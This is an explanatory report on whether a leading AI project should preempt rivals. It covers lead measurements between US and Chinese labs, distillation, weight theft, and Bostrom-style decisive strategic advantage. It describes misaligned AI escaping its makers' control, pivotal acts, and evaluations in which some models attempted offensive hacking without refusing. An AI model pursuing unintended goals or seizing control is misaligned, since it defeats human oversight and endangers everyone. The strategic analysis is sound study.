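# How the size and durability of a leading AI project's lead bear on the need for preemption

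## What would make preemption necessary, and why does a lead matter?

In writing on AI strategy, preemption means stopping another AI project before it produces a dangerous system. This could involve diplomatic pressure, sanctions, sabotage, a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, military force. The case for preemption usually starts from a situation in which one project, the leader, has the most capable AI systems in the world, and these systems are aligned, meaning they pursue what their makers intend. Other projects, the followers, could reach the same capabilities later. At least one follower may build an equally powerful system that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals nobody intended, and its makers may be unable to stop it.

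While its lead lasts, the leader can do things that nobody else can. It can use that time to strengthen defences, for instance by having its AI find and repair the security holes that a hostile system would exploit. It can also use the time to stop the followers. A leader ten years ahead has little reason to attack anyone, but ten days is too short to build much before the next project arrives. Most of the argument concerns leads between these extremes, where it matters how long the lead is, whether it lasts, and what the leader can get done in that time.

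### Preemption and prevention

The word comes from the study of war, where it has a narrower sense. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes a preemptive attack as one launched in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. The attacker wants to strike first rather than second. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War, is the standard example. A preventive attack is a response to a less immediate threat. The attacker usually expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981.

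By that standard, most of what AI writers call preemption is preventive action. A follower six months away from a dangerous system is not about to attack anybody. It may have no hostile plans, since the feared harm would come from a system that its makers failed to control, and they would be among the victims. Preemption in the strict sense would apply only at the end, such as when a follower is about to switch on a system that the leader has good reason to think is misaligned. The looser usage has a precedent in the 2002 US National Security Strategy, which also called strikes against distant threats preemptive. AI writers usually use the term in this broad sense, for both near and distant threats.

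The difference between preemption and prevention still matters for anyone deciding whether to strike. RAND notes that international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually not preventive ones. RAND also reduces the decision to two variables: how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack, and how much better off the attacker would be for going first. In AI, these two considerations conflict. A leader with a long lead can act early, while its followers are weak, but that is also when it knows least about what they will build. A military advantage is also not always enough reason to strike. In October 1973, Israel chose not to preempt Egypt because the political damage would have outweighed the considerable advantage of striking first.

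### Where the question comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the size of a lead central to the subject. One chapter, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), asks whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The answer depends on how far the leader is ahead and on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Takeoff may last weeks, months or years, and the shorter it is, the more a given lead matters. In the historical technology races that Bostrom looked at, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead.

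In a dissent contributed to Grace's summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group that is ahead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A project can therefore lead the field in AI and still be far too weak to stop anyone. The 10,000-fold figure dates from 2014, and the required increase falls as budgets grow, but the objection does not depend on that figure.

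Bostrom's main historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells. The United States could see that the Soviet Union would get nuclear weapons. One option was to threaten a nuclear first strike and, if necessary, carry it out. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was a prominent advocate of preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported it too. The other option was the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. It collapsed when Stalin recognised that the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted. The United States did not strike, the Soviet Union built its own bomb, and the two did not fight a nuclear war. This is some evidence that a shrinking lead need not force the leader to preempt. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Soviet government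 controlled its bombs and had reason to fear retaliation, whereas threatening a government does not restrain an AI system that the government cannot control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if other projects will be able to build a world-destroying AI soon after the first one could, it is not enough for the first project to build a safe system and leave it unused. The project has to use the system for what he calls a pivotal act, one deed that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Yudkowsky offers this as a rough gauge of the power required and does not recommend it. He argues that a system weak enough to be harmless could not carry out a pivotal act, so the leader would have to trust its AI at a level of ability where a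 mistake is fatal.

An essay written in reply, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from one institution's act, because an institution's willingness to carry out such an act has side effects that might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act from happening. MIRI (2025) describes moving from technical research on building such AI safely, its main work until about 2022, to raising an alarm about the race. By MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the institute had compared several governance scenarios and judged a global halt to frontier development the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. A halt binds the leader along with the followers, but somebody would still have to act against a project that broke it.

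Holden Karnofsky, now at the AI company Anthropic, uses the name "the deployment problem" for the practical question of what a careful leader should do with its systems while others catch up. Karnofsky imagines a company that is close to building extremely powerful AI and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy anything comparable. If the company moves too fast, it may cause a catastrophe itself, but if it holds back, somebody less careful may cause one. Karnofsky would mostly have the company guard its models against theft, make deals with competitors, share safety methods, and use aligned systems to patch software and watch for misaligned ones. Force is a fallback, for use only if these measures look unable to stop dangerous systems from being deployed, which could become clear even before the company has aligned systems of its own. The measures might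 fail because dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times the resources behind them, because alignment methods that worked at first could fail as systems advance, or because careless developers could put in more resources and pull ahead. Karnofsky would then have governments suppress dangerous development, if need be by cyberattack or a credible military threat. Yudkowsky, by contrast, treats stopping other developers as the main task.

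### Two clocks

Karnofsky's version suggests comparing two lengths of time, both starting when the leader has aligned systems powerful enough to help. One is the time until the first dangerous follower arrives, and the other is the time until the world's defences could withstand that follower's system. If the defences would be ready first, the leader can wait. Preemption looks necessary only if the follower would arrive first, and even then only if stopping the followers is possible and would do less harm than waiting.

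Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a follower that will build a misaligned system, and adequate defences take four months. The defences will be ready two months before the follower builds its system. Attacking the follower would add the dangers of a conflict and provide little extra protection, except in case the dates were misjudged. Now suppose the defences take 18 months. The follower builds its system in month six, and the world lacks adequate defences for the next year. The lead is six months in both cases, so its length alone cannot show whether preemption is needed.

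In the second case, the leader is twelve months short, so preemption would have to delay every dangerous follower by that much, but would not have to end their work for good. Tighter security might supply some of the twelve months by making the leader's work harder to copy, and an agreement to slow down might supply more. A larger effort on defence might cut the time needed for it from 18 months to ten. Force is one of several ways to close the gap and has to be judged against the others.

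Some bookkeeping makes the comparison of harms more exact. Let *H* be the harm that a misaligned system would do to an unprepared world, and *q* the chance that the follower brings this about if left alone. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to stop the follower succeeds, and *C* the harm done by the attempt, including any war that it starts. Waiting then costs *qH* on average. Stopping costs *C* + (1 − *p*)*qH*, because a failed attempt leaves the danger in place. Stopping is the lesser evil when

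*C* < *pqH*.

If *q* is one in five and *p* is one in two, the attempt must do less than a tenth of the harm it is meant to avert. If defences will be ready in four months, *q* is close to zero and hardly any attack passes. If *H* is human extinction, almost any attack passes unless *p* or *q* is tiny, so the decision depends on two probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. The calculation also overstates the case for attacking, since it leaves out the chance that a failed attempt would make the follower angrier, better hidden and more hurried.

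The time needed to build adequate defences depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. That time may be short if protection is cheap, but if one attacker can undo the work of a hundred defenders, defences may never be adequate, and then no lead is long enough by itself.

The leader also has a limited time, called the window, in which it can stop the followers without unacceptable harm or expense. The window can close before the arrival clock runs out, for example because a follower has moved its computers where nobody can find or reach them. In the 18-month case, a window that closes in month three would force the leader to decide by then, with three months' less evidence than it would have had in month six.

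The arrival clock is related to the leader's lead but not identical to it. The simplest measure of the lead is the calendar lead. If the leader reaches some capability in January and the follower reaches it in July, the calendar lead is six months. AI can speed up AI research, and the speed-up factor is how many times faster that research advances with AI help than without. The effective lead is the number of months that the leader's progress during the calendar lead would have taken without AI help. With a steady speed-up factor of four, a calendar lead of six months is an effective lead of 24 months. The extra progress may help the leader a great deal with software defences and rather less with anything that people must manufacture and install.

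A lead can be measured by its backward gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or by its forward gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. A follower with a backward gap of six months might have a forward gap of twelve because it is short of chips, or of three because it can copy the leader. One way to copy is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability. Stealing the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is quicker and cuts the forward gap to almost nothing, because whoever holds the weights can run the model. If a developer releases open weights, which anyone can download, every follower gets that model without theft. The arrival clock depends on the forward gap, and only if the nearest follower is the dangerous one. If the project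 in second place is careful and the one in third place is not, the leader has longer than its calendar lead suggests.

### What the comparison takes for granted

All of this assumes that the leader's own systems are aligned. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three camps, two of which disagree on this point. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and power of the technology, but expect the builder to lose control of it. If they are right, a dangerous system arrives on the day the leader succeeds, and stopping the followers only removes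 that system's rivals. Trying to lengthen the lead may increase the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety.

The followers may also be less dangerous than the leader supposes. The third camp that Amadori and colleagues describe, the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without giving anyone overwhelming military power or threatening human survival. If that is right, there is nothing to preempt. A follower may also be as careful as the leader, in which case stopping it would remove a potential ally in building defences. Or its systems may be perfectly aligned with a government that the leader dislikes. That can be a serious threat, but it is an ordinary threat from a rival state, and deterrence has some record against those.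 A leader has obvious motives for treating a rival's AI as misaligned. Rendall and colleagues judge that even China, the most discussed follower, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

Finally, the leader has to know that it leads. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what a system can do are also imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead, or each fear that it was about to be overtaken. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. In Grace's summary, Bostrom thought that very large projects might be easy to monitor but that small ones designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. A leader that stopped every rival it knew about could therefore still miss a secret project.

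## How large is the lead today, and how is it measured?

Estimates of the American lead over China published in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months, sometimes for the same models. Nearly all start from benchmarks, sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Analysts then convert the scores into a length of time, and their choice of method can change the estimate by several months.

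### From scores to months

The best-documented conversion comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch first merges the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to separate how able a pupil is from how hard the questions were. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, Epoch estimates a capability *C* for every model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *k* for every benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

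σ(*k*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch fits all these numbers together so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones. A model can therefore get a rating without having taken every test, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test counts. On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

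Epoch converts the gap from points to months by calculating it for each day. It takes the best Chinese model released by that day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time between that date and the day in question. It averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. It reached 14 because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

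On 31 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had 146.8, more than a point higher, so the look-back stops just before o3's release in mid-April, giving a gap of eight and a half months. By May 2026, Epoch had refitted the index with more results, and the score for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released that December, had risen from 144.6 to 146.5, although the model itself had not changed. The new score put it within a point of both o3 and xAI's Grok 4, so the look-back now runs only to the release of GPT-5 in August, and the gap for the same day drops to under five months. A revision of about two points, well inside Epoch's own margin of error, reduced the measured lead by almost half.

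Epoch AI uses a looser test for whether open-weight models have caught up. It resamples its benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. By that test, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in Epoch's earlier study of 2023 to October 2025. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher central score. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this largely measures the same followers a second time. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

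A given gap in points also corresponds to less time than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. If a follower had stayed ten points behind the leader throughout, its lag in months would have fallen by nearly half, even though the gap in capability stayed the same.

All of these figures are backward gaps, meaning how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How soon the follower will reach the leader's current level depends on the forward gap. If the leader is *G* points ahead and improves by *a* points a year while the follower improves by *b*, the backward gap is *G*/*a* years and the forward gap is *G*/*b* years. The two are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate.

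The backward and forward gaps were far from equal on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. Anthropic published a score for it only on its own version of the index, which scaling01 converts to about 161 on Epoch's scale. The best Chinese model that day, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, had 150, roughly where the American frontier had stood until mid-November, so the backward gap by Epoch's one-point rule was just over four and a half months. The forward gap was 11 months by scaling01's extension of the Chinese trend line, which reaches 161 in March 2027, with a 90% band from just under nine months to just over 14. Separate trend lines for Z.ai and its Beijing rival Moonshot AI reach 161 in late December 2026, after about eight and a half to nine months. The American frontier had covered those 11 points in under five months. Each forecast rests on only a few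 data points, and a single good Chinese release could prove them wrong, but a leader who planned around the backward gap would probably have underestimated its remaining time by several months.

### Why the same models give different answers

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the model performance figures behind this conclusion. In May 2023 the best American model scored more than 1,300 points on Arena and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by only 39 points, or 2.7%.

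Arena is a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like chess ratings, so a lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the leading model in about 56% of decided contests. Expressing that lead as 2.7% of the rating means very little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding a thousand points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. Many models can also fall within a small gap. In mid-2026, FutureSearch (2026) found that the best model that was clearly open-weight was 36 Arena points behind the top model but ranked about 27th. Arena measures the differences that voters notice, and people asking everyday questions often can't tell a very strong model from a fairly strong one.

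The US government's figure comes from much harder tasks. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI uses a simpler form of item response theory, without the slope, and gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It settled on its benchmarks before seeing any results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. Some of the scores make the reason plain:

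| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics, OTIS-AIME 2025 (public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing real software faults (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
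| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

Every model scores close to the maximum on the first two rows, which leaves little room for a gap. The gap appears on tasks that are harder or that developers could not have practised on. Epoch similarly warns that its four-month figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers tune them more heavily for public ones. This and the looser rule for ties probably account for most of the difference between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight in the same spring.

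By summer CAISI's own estimate of the lead had fallen slightly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, as level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December. In cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. Z.ai had ranked its model's coding between two versions of Opus newer than 4.6, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on the private software test.

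Estimates of the lead disagreed most over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), a note by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Kimi K3 third in the world on the firm's Intelligence Index, where the top three models, each from a different laboratory, are within three points of each other. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". Applying one method to two indexes, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's.

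In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reweighted its index towards Kimi K3's strongest area, agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. By scaling01's count, those tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar emphasis, with 24 on agentic tasks or images and none on hacking, biology or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was near the frontier as a coding assistant, but on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

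Kimi K3 was also well behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government evaluators, found that it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. The evaluators also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models used about half of them to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. These results matter more than Arena votes for judging the danger from a follower's systems, because a hostile system would need to be good at breaking into computers but would not need people to prefer its answers.

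### The second half of 2026

Published estimates of China's AI gap with the US kept shrinking until October. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3%.

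Artificial Analysis then replaced much of its test, between 24 October and 1 November according to the model gallery kept by Raschka (2026). Artificial Analysis says the new version gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It includes simulated office projects that run over several weeks, changes to real open-source software, and scientific work done on a computer. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, gives the ranking in early December. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 12th with 47, 28% below the leader. It ranked fourth under the old version.

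Kimi K3.1 Pro only came out on 23 October and is the same model in both rankings, so its fall does not show a Chinese collapse within two months. According to 祁, the new tests revealed a difference that the old ones had missed, which fits CAISI's results from the spring. But the revision may not explain the whole fall. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) also ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth at times, but with 46 to 47 points, the same score as in the December table, and only 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. If that ranking already used the new version, the rest of the drop came from newer American models passing it.

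There are other signs that the gap has widened. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and may slip into 2027. Both are expectations about what Chinese laboratories will do next. For models already released, the evidence seems to best support a backward gap of about six months and a longer forward gap.

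### A lead over whom?

The comparisons so far have mostly been with China, but the size of the lead depends heavily on which follower is chosen. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in 16 days. Its GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 159 on Epoch's index, within the range of 158 to 166 that scaling01 gives for Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview. ProPakistani (2026) reports that Epoch ranked it first, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. It was the first time in over a year that Anthropic had led the index. The leading project can change from one release to the next, and its lead over the nearest competitor is a matter of weeks.

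The lead also depends on the task. In CAISI's July tests, GPT-5.5 solved more hacking challenges than Mythos Preview, 71% against 66%, and the two were about level at rewriting programs. Mythos Preview was better at building working attacks from known software flaws, scoring 57% against 41%. That skill matters a great deal for both attack and defence, so Anthropic had a substantial lead over OpenAI in an important area that spring, though no clear lead overall.

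Developers of open-weight models took much longer. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo, an American model, took 177 days to reach the level of Fable 5 on a measure called the Progress Index. The gap is about eight months if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. On the same measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model that EconoTimes does not name and that may not have been the best available. According to scaling01's forecast, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027, and those dates have not yet arrived.

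The case for preemption depends on a third lead, over the nearest project that would build a dangerous system without being able to control it. No one publishes an estimate of this lead in months, because that would require judging how careful each project is as well as how capable. The closest thing to evidence comes from tests of safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when the British and American evaluators asked for it, and GLM-5.2 never refused a task in CAISI's test of attack-building. This carelessness about misuse by customers is a reason for concern about how these companies would handle a more dangerous system, but the tests don't measure whether they, or the American laboratories, could keep a powerful model under control.

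The relevant lead is a few weeks if the careless project is the second-placed American laboratory, and perhaps six months or more if it is a Chinese developer. A leader that needs four months to prepare its defences could wait only in the second case. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and modify it. For dangers that come from running or adapting an existing model, the nearest careless actor is therefore no further behind than the best open-weight release, even if every major developer is careful.

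### Models nobody outside has seen

Public benchmarks can only date a model from its release, and laboratories use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, although scaling01 notes that this may not have been the final version. The announcement gave access only to selected organisations, and the general public first got a model of comparable ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. An analyst who relied on general releases would have dated this level of capability three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using it.

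Outsiders can only guess how much of the lead is hidden. In July scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished training the successors to their public models, and suggested that longer safety testing at American laboratories might add another month to their real lead. Epoch also lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate of the gap may be too low. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) asked Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, what the laboratories can see that outsiders cannot. Denain did not think that OpenAI or Anthropic had seen a particular result that would justify much more alarm than the public evidence does. Internal teams might still get an early warning, for example by measuring how much more new training methods achieve with the same computing power.

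Followers hold models back too, and this affects the measured gap in the opposite direction. If the leader releases its models *d* months after first using them and the follower waits *e* months, then

true gap = public gap + *d* − *e*.

If the public gap is five months, and the leader waits three and a half months to release a model while the follower waits one, the true gap is seven and a half months. The public gap is accurate when both wait equally long. A leader deciding whether to strike would probably compare its own unreleased model with the follower's latest public one, and so overestimate its lead by however long the follower has held back its best model.

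## What makes a lead shrink or last?

A follower catches up partly through its own research and partly by taking over work that the leader has already done. Taking over that work shortens the forward gap, often without the leader noticing. Ideas reach followers through papers and through employees who change jobs. Followers can also learn from the answers of the leader's model, or get the whole model by stealing its weights. They buy, rent or smuggle chips made by the leader's suppliers. A leader that plans to wait needs to know how much time it could lose in each of these ways, and whether it can prevent or reduce the loss.

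### Published research and staff

Papers and new colleagues spare a follower from repeating experiments that failed. Sometimes rivals only need to learn that something works, because they then know where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several laboratories also followed within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Epoch guesses that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that o1 did, but calls this guess speculative.

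The delay may be getting shorter. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that open models match the first closed model of each generation in half the time it took them in the previous generation. The leader has usually moved on to a newer model by then, so the halving is better evidence of how fast ideas spread than of how far behind the followers are.

A follower also has to turn the idea into a model. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would make further progress in that time. Followers that copy also still have to run experiments. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

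Ideas and people also move towards the leader. Researchers at the richest laboratories read the open literature, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior staff about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and Epoch doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a gap of that size. A leader can slow the spread of its ideas by publishing less, but departing staff still take what they know with them.

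### Why a model's answers carry its ability

A language model learns by predicting text, so if it trains on a stronger model's step-by-step solutions to problems, it learns to write such steps itself. The leader used a great deal of computing power to find out which steps work, while the follower only has to collect them.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures this effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Before further training, the model answered under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3%. Training on the written reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%, so nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. On a harder set of problems, training on final answers alone brought the model to 11%, and training on the reasoning brought it to between 12% and 16%.

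Developers can guard against distillation by hiding their models' reasoning steps. Google at first showed users Gemini's full reasoning but quickly stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Hiding the steps is only a partial remedy, because student models in *The Distillation Game* also learned something from summaries of the reasoning.

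A small model can gain only so much from training on a stronger model's output. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, one with 32 billion weights scored 73% on competition mathematics and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%, compared with 80% for R1.

The student's starting ability also seems to matter. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests a form of distillation in which small students write their own attempts and the teacher corrects them. After training, the students solved more problems on the first try, but only 50% to 87% as many as they could solve with many tries before training. At most an eighth of the improvement came from problems they had never solved before, so the training mostly made existing ability more reliable. The result is only a hint about what Chinese laboratories can achieve, because outsiders can't use this exact method on a closed model and a large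 student might gain more.

Reinforcement learning probably sets a more important limit. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a checker marks the results, and the training strengthens whatever worked. The best models get much of their skill this way. According to Interconnects, generating the model's own attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. A follower that copies reasoning from a stronger model therefore still needs chips, problems and good engineers.

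*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes reasoning copied from another model as little more than a convenient start. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without copied examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American ones do, but copying from a model is much cheaper.

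Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation cuts a follower's computing needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be larger for a single narrow skill.

### What the Americans allege and how China answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share too small to make a noticeable difference to its next model, but estimates that the other two could have obtained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used only 20 billion tokens of comparable data.

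Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) puts the total for all four companies at 44.8 million or more, and stresses that these are Anthropic's own counts. Just Security reports that OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek to a House committee. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

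The broadest accusation came from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, said it significantly shortened development, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

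The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If that is true, some of Fable 5's ability reached a rival's product about five weeks after Anthropic released the model.

The advisory warrants some caution. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the copying that distillation is the core of the strategy, but a company can copy a great deal and still owe most of its progress to other work. At least one detail also looks wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used it for later versions of V3, but not in the period given.

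Chinese officials had already answered the complaint in July, at talks in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to copy American models.

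The same US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert doesn't consider it crucial, and *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* predicts that Chinese progress would not slow much without it.

The timing doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories depend on copying. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell to about three points in January 2025 and was back at nine by November, even though the alleged copying grew over that period. American progress may have sped up more than copying helped. SCSP warns that such curves can't be used to separate Chinese engineering from copied ability. The evidence better supports the view that copying saves these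 laboratories a lot of time and money than the claim that they could not keep up without it. Cutting a laboratory off from copying completely and watching its next models would be a better test, but nobody has managed to do that.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of the leader's secret model immediately has a model just as good, without having to learn from its answers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" this way. The adversary could also remove the model's safeguards.

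What the thief can do with the model depends on its chips. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run roughly a tenth as many copies. Nor do the weights come with the training data, the software or the people who know how to build the next version, so the leader can pull ahead again. If the thief improves at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace, the backward gap *t* months after the theft is

(1 − *r*)*t*.

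A thief that progresses at half the leader's pace is three months behind again six months after the theft. A stolen model good enough to do AI research would supply some of the expertise the thief lacks and raise its relative pace, *r*. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of such a model would leave American laboratories with no lead to use to work on safety.

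A shortage of chips also does little to reduce dangers that need only a few running copies of a stolen model. A stolen copy of an aligned model would at first be aligned too, but the thief would have good reason to retrain it for its own purposes and might do so badly, leaving it misaligned. The leader would then face the kind of system it had hoped to have months to prepare for.

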